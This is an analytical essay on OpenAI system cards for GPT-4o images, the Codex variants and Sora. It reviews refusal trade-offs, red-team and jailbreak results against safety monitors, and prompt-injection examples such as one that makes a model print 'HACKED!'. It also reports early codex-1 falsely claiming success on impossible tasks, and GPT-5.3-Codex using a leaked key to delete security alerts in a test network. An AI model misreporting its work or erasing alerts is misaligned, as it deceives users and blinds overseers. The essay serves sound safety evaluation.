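OpenAI named three abilities that its earlier image generators lacked and that brought new risks:

- Image-to-image transformation: the model can take one or more images and produce a changed or related one. Someone could use this to alter a photograph of a real person.
- Photorealism: some of the output looks like photographs.
- Instruction following: the model can carry out detailed instructions and produce readable text and instructional diagrams.

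Instruction following matters most for dangerous knowledge, because a correctly labeled diagram can teach someone a procedure. OpenAI said in its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with about five to eight. One example is a patent-style drawing of a vehicle with triangular wheels, with the front and back wheels labeled. OpenAI picked it from about 16 attempts, so a typical result was probably worse.

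The older generator, DALL·E 3, was a separate model that made pictures from prompts GPT-4 wrote after talking with the user. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. OpenAI described the new generator as an autoregressive model embedded in GPT-4o. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it, which here includes the conversation and any uploaded pictures.

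GPT-4o may still have used diffusion to render its images. A sample image in the launch post shows a whiteboard sketch of the process, in which a transformer, the type of network behind language models, passes its output to a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. If the sketch is accurate, the important change would be that a model with GPT-4's kind of general knowledge now worked out the picture itself instead of describing it to another model in words. The whiteboard also lists "vast world knowledge" as an advantage of the approach.

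### The safety stack

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a labelled diagram of how to break into a locked car. Three layers could stop the request:

1. The chat model decides whether to call the image generator, and its safety training may lead it to refuse.
2. If it makes the call, classifiers check the text and any uploaded images. They can block the request before the generator draws anything.
3. Once the picture exists, more classifiers check it for child sexual abuse material, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies checks it against the other rules. The user sees the picture only if it passes.

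OpenAI applied the same layers more strictly to users it believed to be under 18 and blocked some more categories of images for them. It did not allow children under 13 to use its products.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had also used lists of blocked words and had ChatGPT remove the names of public figures from prompts. The addendum lists neither safeguard. OpenAI now allowed pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out, though it still refused to imitate the style of a living artist. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals" and towards preventing real-world harm. For example, the model had previously refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive.

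### Safer images and more refusals

OpenAI tested the stack on three sets of prompts. For the first, outside red teamers from its own network and from Scale AI tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. For the second, it generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its policies, some with uploaded images. The third consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real use.

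OpenAI ran each set with and without refusals by the chat model. The other two layers were on throughout.

| Prompts | not_unsafe, without chat refusals | not_unsafe, with | not_overrefuse, without | not_overrefuse, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

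On the human red teamers' prompts, chat refusals stopped 16 more forbidden images per 1,000 forbidden requests but also blocked 85 more permitted requests per 1,000. On the synthetic prompts, the corresponding figures were 6 and 69.

In *Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the extra layer "seems like a bad deal" but might be justified if it caught some of the worst cases, such as identifiable child abuse material. The two scores can't show whether it does, because a mildly gory picture and a sexual deepfake each count as one failure.

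The case for the layer is stronger than the raw differences suggest. Without it, 45 of every 1,000 forbidden requests from the human red teamers succeeded, and with it 29 did, so it removed over a third of the remaining failures. The inconvenience to ordinary users also seems small, since the layer blocked only three more permitted requests per 1,000 on the real-world prompts. The permitted requests in the red-teaming sets were probably closer to being forbidden. But the benefit on the real-world prompts was equally small, at three forbidden images per 1,000.

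The trade-off was steepest for violent, abusive or hateful images. On the human red teamers' prompts in this category, chat refusals raised not_unsafe from 0.914 to 0.952 but cut not_overrefuse from 0.917 to 0.795, so the full system blocked about one in five permitted requests. OpenAI's rules depended heavily on context, generally allowing violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings, but not graphic photorealistic violence in certain contexts or praise for extremists. OpenAI admitted that such boundaries are hard to draw, but blocking a fifth of permitted requests fits poorly with the aim of fewer blanket refusals.

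The system did worst at avoiding forbidden output on the real-world prompts, which is odd because nobody was attacking it there. OpenAI did not explain this. The red-teaming scores may be too high, because a recorded conversation cannot adapt to the system's new responses as a determined attacker would. The three sets may also contain different mixes of topics. Either way, 0.971 is not a reliable estimate of how the system would perform against someone who kept trying. The real-world set contained only text prompts, so it could not test the editing of uploaded photographs.

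### Children and bias

At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, but they could generate photorealistic children from a text description, subject to its other rules. To enforce the ban, OpenAI built a classifier that labels each upload as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. An image containing both an adult and a child should be labeled as a child.

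OpenAI tested the classifier on almost 4,000 images. It recognized 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic images of children, and 80% of the images it labelled as children really showed one. At those rates, it missed about 33 images of children and wrongly flagged about 270 others. It recognized only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so it would sometimes stop young-looking adults from editing photographs of themselves. This is reasonable because a wrongly blocked edit does much less harm than a sexualized picture of a real child. OpenAI also compared uploads with known abuse material, using a tool from the child-safety organization Thorn, and banned accounts after a confirmed match.

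The addendum compares GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 on bias. OpenAI gave both systems prompts such as "a doctor", without specifying gender or race, and ran each prompt 20 times.

| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images of men | 86% | 79% |
| Images of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

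GPT-4o's output was more varied than DALL·E 3's on every measure, although it still showed men and white people more often than other groups. OpenAI also tested whether the models added variety where history rules it out, such as in a picture of the founding fathers. GPT-4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

### The footnote on catastrophic risk

In the footnote, OpenAI wrote that under its Preparedness Framework the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those it had run for GPT-4o. This statement covers only what the policy required, so readers had to infer that the old ratings still held. For GPT-4V, OpenAI had at least asserted that image input made no meaningful difference to the relevant capabilities.

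The claim about procedure may well be correct. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's earlier promise to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, and releasing an image generator does not obviously involve such a doubling. But the footnote does not identify the rule OpenAI applied, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

Those earlier catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o had used text, apart from the voice study of persuasion. Some outside red teamers used a version of the model that could produce images, but OpenAI included no results for image output in GPT-4o's system card.

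On the next page of the addendum, OpenAI warned that without safety controls the feature could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". It listed this among the risks that the new abilities could create and previous models could not. The warning and the footnote are compatible if OpenAI meant ordinary weapons such as guns, since the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But OpenAI did not limit the warning to such weapons, and drawing a diagram of laboratory equipment relies on instruction following as much as drawing a diagram of a gun does.

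### Tests of illicit instructions

OpenAI tested whether the safety stack blocked images that gave instructions for illicit activities. The category covers weapons, violent wrongdoing and other crimes such as theft.

| Prompts | Cases | Chat refusals | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 25 | Off | 0.999 | 0.959 |
| Human red teaming | 25 | On | 0.999 | 0.959 |
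| Automated red teaming | 309 | Off | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| Automated red teaming | 309 | On | 0.977 | 0.948 |

The scores are high, but OpenAI reported only 25 human-written cases for illicit instructions, compared with 364 for erotic content and 1,266 for violent, abusive or hateful images. The score of 0.999 is also puzzling. If each case is run once and either passes or fails, one failure among 25 would lower the score to 0.96, and no failures would give exactly 1. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or used a finer scale, but the addendum contains no explanation.

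OpenAI gave no separate figures for weapons, so the number of cases about them is unknown. Some of the 25 may have concerned shoplifting.

A larger set would still have tested for harmful content rather than capability. The automatic grader did not measure whether a forbidden diagram was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it.

### An earlier test of dangerous diagrams

When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 in 2023, red teamers asked it for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported that they found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and building such a weapon also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get. The DALL·E 3 system card includes a cutaway drawing of a chemical bomblet and a picture of a molecule of the nerve agent tabun, both scientifically wrong.

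This result offers little reassurance about GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the new generator as much better at following instructions, drawing diagrams and using what the model knows, so its pictures might not be as inaccurate as DALL·E 3's. The need for materials applies equally to both systems, and GPT-4o had its own refusals. OpenAI could have repeated the exercise with GPT-4o with little extra work, since it already had the method and had hired red teamers for the launch.

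Few people seem to have noticed the omission at the time. Mowshowitz, who normally reads system cards for their findings on catastrophic risk, set the subject aside because "this is an image model". He admitted that he had not thought seriously about pictures that contain harmful true information, and agreed that people might use them to get information the model would not give them in text.

### The case for relying on the old tests

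OpenAI did not defend the footnote at length, but the argument that text results set an upper limit for voice can also be made for images. GPT-4o uses the same network for text and images, so if it could not explain how to make a biological weapon, it probably could not draw the process correctly either.

The text results also left some room for error. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats after a study that included a version of the model trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a low rating in this category means that a model's information is about as useful as that of textbooks and search engines. A High rating would have required the model to give meaningfully improved help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Since textbooks already contain diagrams, it seems very unlikely that illustrations alone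 would have raised GPT-4o from low to High.

GPT-4o's refusals had also carried over from text to speech. But OpenAI scored the spoken answers from transcripts, and a picture can't be scored from text alone unless all its dangerous content is in its written labels.

The defence is weakest where it assumes that text tests capture everything the model can express in a picture. OpenAI trained the generator on images and text together, so it could have learned what a piece of equipment looks like without being able to describe it well. A picture can also help a reader who would misunderstand the same facts in prose, for instance by showing how parts fit together. The framework's definitions concern how much a model assists someone, in whatever form, so if images gave meaningfully more help than text, that would count.

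The conclusion about biological threats was probably still right in March 2025, but it was inferred from text and would become less reliable as models learned more and drew better. In April 2026, OpenAI tested a later image generator for biological risk, and an expert judged a few of its pictures accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, for a subsequent version, OpenAI had the model write its answers to existing text tests inside images.

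The defence works less well for persuasion, which was then one of the framework's catastrophic risks and the one on which GPT-4o rated highest, at marginally medium. A model needs no dangerous knowledge to make a convincing photograph of something that never happened, so text tests are a poor guide to the photograph's effect. Red teamers had already used DALL·E 3 to make realistic pictures of fictitious political events, and OpenAI was now releasing a more photorealistic generator while loosening its rules on public figures. The framework explicitly covered static content as well as conversations. Pictures would have had to add a great deal to reach the High level, which OpenAI defined as the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and a medium rating did not prevent release. But although OpenAI had compared GPT-4o's articles, chatbots and voice with human persuasion, it published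 no such comparison for its pictures.

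## Coding variants: the Codex addenda of 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI added speech and pictures to GPT-4o, it could argue that the new features didn't change the model's knowledge. OpenAI needs a different argument for coding variants, because it makes them by training a model further. The inputs and outputs stay much the same, but the further training may have changed any of the model's abilities.

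OpenAI builds these variants for Codex, an agent that reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands. The table covers five variants. One of the tests it lists is for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or code file.

| Model | Document | Tests reported for the variant | Taken over from earlier models | Biological verdict | Cyber verdict |
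|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 (May 2025) | Addendum to the o3 and o4-mini card | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, malware requests, prompt injection, false claims of success | The evidence for all catastrophic-risk verdicts | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | Addendum to the GPT-5 card | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, malware requests, prompt injection, hacking (no scores) | Biological verdict and safeguards | High | Below High |
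| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Own card | As above with hacking scores, plus image input, destructive actions, biology, AI self-improvement | Biological safeguards | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 card | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, cyber requests, destructive actions, biology, hacking, AI self-improvement | Biological safeguards | High | Below High |
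| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Own card | Forbidden content, cyber requests, destructive actions, biology, hacking, AI self-improvement | Biological safeguards, and much of the red teaming of the cyber safeguards | High | High |

### codex-1 and the coding score

OpenAI made codex-1 by training its reasoning model o3 on real coding tasks. Most of the new safety work in OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) concerned risks specific to a coding agent. For example, early versions often claimed to have finished tasks that were impossible. After further training, the model correctly reported failure in 85% of such cases, up from 15%.

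OpenAI reported no new tests of codex-1 for catastrophic risk. It referred to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, in which o3 had stayed below the High threshold in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It argued that the extra training had not substantially changed these capabilities, because codex-1 performed about as well as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

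This inherited claim was at least based on a measurement, unlike the footnotes on images in the GPT-4V card and the GPT-4o addendum. But a coding score is most relevant to AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tests largely through engineering tasks. It is less relevant to hacking and almost irrelevant to biology. OpenAI also compared codex-1 with the version of o3 it had announced in December 2024, four months before it published o3's card, so it is unclear whether the card's risk assessment covered that version.

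### The GPT-5-Codex addendum

The addendum for GPT-5-Codex is seven pages long. OpenAI tested the model on difficult prompts in 11 categories of forbidden content, and it did better than GPT-5's reasoning model in seven and worse in four. The largest drops were 0.036, for harassment and for self-harm instructions. OpenAI attributed the lower scores to "natural noise" but gave no margins of error. It also wrote that GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on all of these tests, but in its own figures o3 did better on sexual content involving minors, scoring 0.957 to GPT-5-Codex's 0.945.

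GPT-5-Codex refused all of a set of malware requests chosen by policy experts, while codex-1 had refused 98%. Both models scored 0.98 for ignoring prompt injections.

GPT-5-Codex was more exposed to prompt injection than codex-1, so its unchanged score on such attacks is less reassuring than it looks. codex-1 worked in a container without internet access, whereas GPT-5-Codex could also run on a user's own computer and read websites if the user allowed it. The two example attacks OpenAI describes are fairly mild. One is meant to make the model stop its task and the other to make it print "HACKED!" as its final answer, but the harms OpenAI worried about were stolen code, hidden backdoors and deleted files. An attacker who can plant text in many places also gets many attempts. If each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds would be about 64%. The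 sandbox is therefore important, because by default it blocks network access and confines edits to the user's project.

OpenAI treated the three categories of catastrophic risk in three different ways:

- Biological and chemical risk: OpenAI kept GPT-5's High rating and safeguards, and reported no new tests.
- Cybersecurity: OpenAI ran two kinds of hacking test on the variant itself and reported "significant improvement", but published no scores. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, found that the model was still below High.
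- AI self-improvement: OpenAI did not mention it, beyond a general reference to GPT-5's card.

Keeping the biological rating was cautious because it also kept the safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, mainly to prepare for more capable versions. Inheriting a rating below High is riskier, since a mistake would leave a dangerous model without the required safeguards. The addendum's weakest point is therefore that it doesn't discuss self-improvement, because a model trained to be a better programmer is an obvious candidate for new tests of whether it can do an AI engineer's job.

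The missing cyber scores also made the verdict hard to assess. Readers learned that the model had improved and that it was still below the threshold, but not how close it was. OpenAI published some of the results two months later.

### How the cyber verdict moved

A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company began using three tests together:

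- Professional capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.
- CVE-Bench is a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI uses the average success rate, because it wants to know how consistent the model is.
- A cyber range is an emulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. The model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

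OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High capability. It does not consider them sufficient, partly because its range is less cluttered and less closely defended than a real network.

OpenAI kept adding scenarios to the range. The table groups the results so that models can be compared on the same ones.

| Model | Four early scenarios | 11 scenarios of December 2025 | 15 scenarios of February 2026 |
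|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 4 | 7 (64%) | 7 (47%), with four not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

The first two rows contain some of the evidence missing from the GPT-5-Codex addendum. GPT-5 failed all four early scenarios, and its coding variant passed two. OpenAI had said the variant's additional training data emphasized a human-like coding style to make the model more usable, but the variant was also better at hacking than GPT-5.

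GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for this model in November. It attributes much of the gain to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. This helps with hacking tasks because they often involve trying many commands that produce long logs.

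OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because it made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench for the sustained operations that define the level. The security company Irregular judged the model less favorably than OpenAI did, finding it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. But Irregular had not made full use of compaction, so its results may understate the model's ability. The Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and more effort to bring out the full capabilities of models tested by third parties.

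#### GPT-5.2-Codex: stronger, but below High

A month later, OpenAI advertised "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" in *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025). Its 21-page *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the details and has far more tests than the two earlier Codex addenda. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best capture-the-flag result so far. It slightly outscored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench but passed one fewer scenario on the cyber range.

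It is also unclear how much the coding training added to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2-Codex passed one more range scenario than its parent model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but through an attack path the designers had not intended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) lists capture-the-flag scores of 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not perform consistently enough to be rated High.

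#### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first High rating

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It was also the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three tests.

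GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on the range. In one scenario, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, analyze it and use a flaw in it to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the oversight, and the model then failed the scenario.

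The gain on CVE-Bench was much smaller, from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs in 102 and could easily be chance. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex short of the threshold on this test. It did not publish the threshold, which lies somewhere between the two scores if it stayed the same. This test alone would be weak grounds for treating the two models differently.

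The capture-the-flag results for GPT-5.3-Codex conflict. The card shows it level with GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional challenges, but the launch post puts it ten points ahead, 77.6% to 67.4%. The posts may use different challenges or scoring from the cards. The 67.4% must have been measured differently from the 76% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as its best model yet on these challenges.

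Irregular's tests gave less support for a jump:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The general model GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as both coding variants in every row. The comparison is rough, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different software from the other two. In December, Irregular had reported 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks, 11 points above the figure in the table, so the setup or the choice of challenges seems to matter a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

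The High rating is therefore best read as a sensible precaution. If it was wrong, some security researchers faced unnecessary checks, but a rating that was too low could have put a tool for large-scale attacks into general use with weaker safeguards.

### Safeguards tested on earlier models

OpenAI added safeguards in response to the new rating. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required frequent users of the model's riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity. It could also route suspicious requests to a less capable model.

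Red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor, using earlier models from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". This is another inherited claim, though about a safeguard rather than a capability. It is fairly plausible because the monitor is a separate model that reads prompts and answers, but a more capable model may write answers that are harder to classify.

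The results were mixed even for the earlier models. Red teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on all six test requests, and 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did test GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor on. The institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, mainly because jailbreaks take effort to find and their users risk detection and a ban.

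### Why the biological verdict stayed the same

The biological verdict changed only once in the Codex line, between codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex. Coding training did not cause that change, because OpenAI had already rated the parent, GPT-5, as High. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, it ran biology tests on each variant, and the results moved little:

| Test | Expert benchmark | Results for the variants |
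|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% (median expert) | All three scored higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | All three scored lower |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, GPT-5.2-Codex four points less, and GPT-5.3-Codex about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |

Further training can therefore move a model across a threshold in one domain and leave its rating in another unchanged. The cyber scores are evidence that it can move a model across a threshold, although GPT-5.3-Codex may also have had a better starting point than its predecessors. The biological rating stayed the same partly because of how the ratings work. It was already High, so a moderate improvement could not have changed it, and OpenAI routinely applied that rating to the GPT-5 series.

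An unchanged rating can also hide a change in behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on the questions about practical knowledge, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This did not affect the rating, because OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it assesses capability. But it suggests that the coding variant was less cautious about biology than its parent model, at least on this test (on the others, every model refused less than 4% of the time). Readers of the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum would not have seen this difference, since its tests of forbidden content compare the model with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and leave out GPT-5.2. A developer that carries over a parent model's capability rating still needs to check whether the new model refuses what its parent refused.

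### A variant without a parent

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, without having released a general GPT-5.3 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) followed on March 3. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) noted that no model called GPT-5.3 Thinking existed and used GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline.

GPT-5.3-Codex therefore had no released parent of its own version, and its card names none. OpenAI described the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. This describes what the model can do but doesn't identify the model OpenAI trained to make it. OpenAI may have started from an unreleased general model, but outsiders could not have consulted a card for that. Similarly, OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on "an update to our foundational reasoning model", which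 it did not name, and gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a full card.

These two models had no parent with a published assessment for an addendum to extend, so a full card was the natural choice. The lack of a parent also rules out the simplest way to measure the effect of coding training, which is to run the same tests before and after it.

OpenAI also reversed the usual direction of inheritance when it based GPT-5.4 Thinking's safeguards for High cyber capability on those it had developed for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to receive such safeguards. GPT-5.3 Instant, released two days earlier, did not have them. OpenAI referred readers to GPT-5.2 Instant for that model's safety approach, even though GPT-5.3-Codex was newer and shared the 5.3 version number.

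## Video: Sora, Sora 2 and the Sora app

OpenAI trained its video generator, Sora, as a separate model, so there was no base model whose catastrophic risk assessment could be carried over. The company announced Sora in February 2024 and released it that December with a full card, the *Sora System Card* (2024). Users could make silent clips of up to 20 seconds from text, images or other videos.

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, inside a new social app also called Sora. The model added speech and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is titled as a full card but works partly as an addendum, because it refers readers to the 2024 card for some safeguards.

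| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Testers in nine countries, more than 15,000 generations | No number of testers, countries or generations |
| Child safety | Age classifier tested on 4,974 images; adult users only | Details left to the 2024 card; new protections for teenage users |
| Likeness | Only some users could upload pictures of people | Real people could appear only if they opted in |
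| Provenance | Metadata, a visible watermark by default, an internal search tool | Metadata, a moving watermark on downloads, internal detection tools |
| Catastrophic risk | One paragraph on four categories, and one on persuasion | Nothing |

Red teamers tested Sora from September to December 2024, while OpenAI was still building the safeguards. They found that medical, science fiction and fantasy settings made it easier to get sexual content, until OpenAI added more filters. They also learned to work in stages, building on the most worrying clip that had got through to make something no single prompt would have produced. OpenAI could also study more than 500,000 requests from about 300 early users, including artists and filmmakers.

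The Sora 2 system card lists the topics that red teamers covered but none of their findings. It credits internal red teamers in the introduction and external ones in a later section. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Sora 2 had more or less testing than the original Sora.

### The argument from inability

OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk from Sora in cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or autonomy, which are three of the four categories in its Preparedness Framework. It reasoned that these risks come from models that interact with computer systems, work with scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, all of which was "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool".

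This is an argument from inability, meaning that the model doesn't need testing because a model of its kind cannot do the harm. Unlike an inherited claim, it doesn't depend on an earlier card. It is convincing for cybersecurity and autonomy, since generating video doesn't let a model run commands on a server.

The argument is less convincing for weapons, because people learn practical skills by watching. Viewers would probably have learned little from a short silent clip made by the 2024 Sora, but OpenAI did not report asking Sora for such a clip, although red teamers had asked DALL·E 3 for dangerous diagrams the year before. The argument also considers only the video generator, while a system card is supposed to cover the whole product. Sora's editor rewrote users' prompts with a language model, which does have scientific knowledge. The rewriting probably added little risk, because one of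 its purposes was to make prompts comply with the rules. But the argument will get weaker as video models improve, and OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world.

For the remaining category, persuasion, OpenAI acknowledged a potential risk from impersonation, misinformation and social engineering. It did not rate Sora's risk in this category or report an experiment like its study of GPT-4o's voice. Instead, it listed safeguards, mainly blocks on public figures and ways to mark videos as AI-generated, since a video may persuade people less if they know it is artificial.

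OpenAI did not repeat any of this for Sora 2. Earlier in 2025, it had removed persuasion, the only category it had considered relevant to video, from the framework. The argument from inability might still have applied to the other categories. However, Sora 2 could generate speech, followed longer instructions and modelled physics more accurately, and such changes would justify re-examining that argument. OpenAI could easily have added a sentence explaining why it thought the earlier reasoning still held.

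### Child safety by reference

The 2024 card has detailed results for a classifier that looked for real children in uploaded images. It caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children, or 97.9%. It also wrongly flagged 366 other images, which brought its precision down to 81%. But 323 of those were drawings and other fictional images of children, and only 36 were realistic pictures of adults, out of 1,370. Real adults therefore had less trouble with the classifier than the precision suggests. (OpenAI seems to have swapped two figures in its table. By its own counts, the classifier was right about 97.4% of realistic adults and 99.3% of fictional ones, not the reverse.)

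For Sora 2, OpenAI referred readers to the 2024 Sora card for "full details" of its measures against child sexual abuse material. Some of these measures, such as comparing uploads with known abuse images, work the same way regardless of which model generates the video.

Other details of the 2024 safeguards no longer matched the product. In 2024, OpenAI allowed only adults to use Sora and rejected any request to animate a picture of someone under 18. Sora 2 was open to teenagers aged 13 and over, who could put themselves into videos. When its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, OpenAI applied tighter limits to the videos made from it. The 2024 safeguards also predated Sora's ability to generate sound. OpenAI published no new child safety scores, so the only measurements came from the 2024 product.

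### The Sora 2 scores

OpenAI did test Sora 2's output filters, in four steps:

1. It gathered thousands of adversarial prompts through red teaming and sorted them by use and policy area.
2. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one that doesn't refuse.
3. It graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test.
4. It passed them through the safety stack, which scanned the frames, captions and audio transcripts, and measured how many it blocked.

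| Content | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The helpful-only version produces plenty of content that the filters should block, so a high score can't come from the model's own refusals. OpenAI had reused much of the safety stack from GPT-4o's image generator, so it made sense to test that stack on video and audio.

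The scores cover only the output filters. Sora 2 also blocked some prompts before generating anything, so the complete system may have let through less than the table shows. The output filters missed 49 of every 1,000 forbidden violent videos in these tests and three of every 1,000 forbidden self-harm videos. They were strictest on self-harm, where they also blocked 54 of every 1,000 permitted videos. OpenAI did not break down the number of prompts by category, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful.

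OpenAI reported no scores for three categories that matter more: using a person's likeness without consent in an otherwise harmless video, false news, and copyrighted characters. All three became public controversies within three weeks.

### A model inside a social network

*Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes an app in which people could remix each other's videos and scroll through a personalized feed. Its main feature was the cameo, which OpenAI later renamed a "character". To create one, users recorded a short video with sound to prove their identity and capture their face and voice. They could then appear in any scene. They chose who else could use their cameo, could withdraw permission, and could see every video that included them, even other people's drafts.

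Much of what was new in the card concerned this app. Safeguards now had to cover comments, profiles and messages as well as videos. The app limited how others could use teenagers' likenesses and included protections against unwanted contact from adults. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), adults could not start a conversation with a teenager, and parents could switch off their child's messages or choose a non-personalized feed. OpenAI also hired more human moderators to deal with bullying.

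OpenAI published no test results for any of these measures. It released the app to its own staff a week before the launch to give them a chance to find faults, but what employees who know one another do with the app does not reliably predict what strangers will make and share. The invitation-only launch in the United States and Canada was effectively the first realistic test.

### Disputes over likeness and copyright

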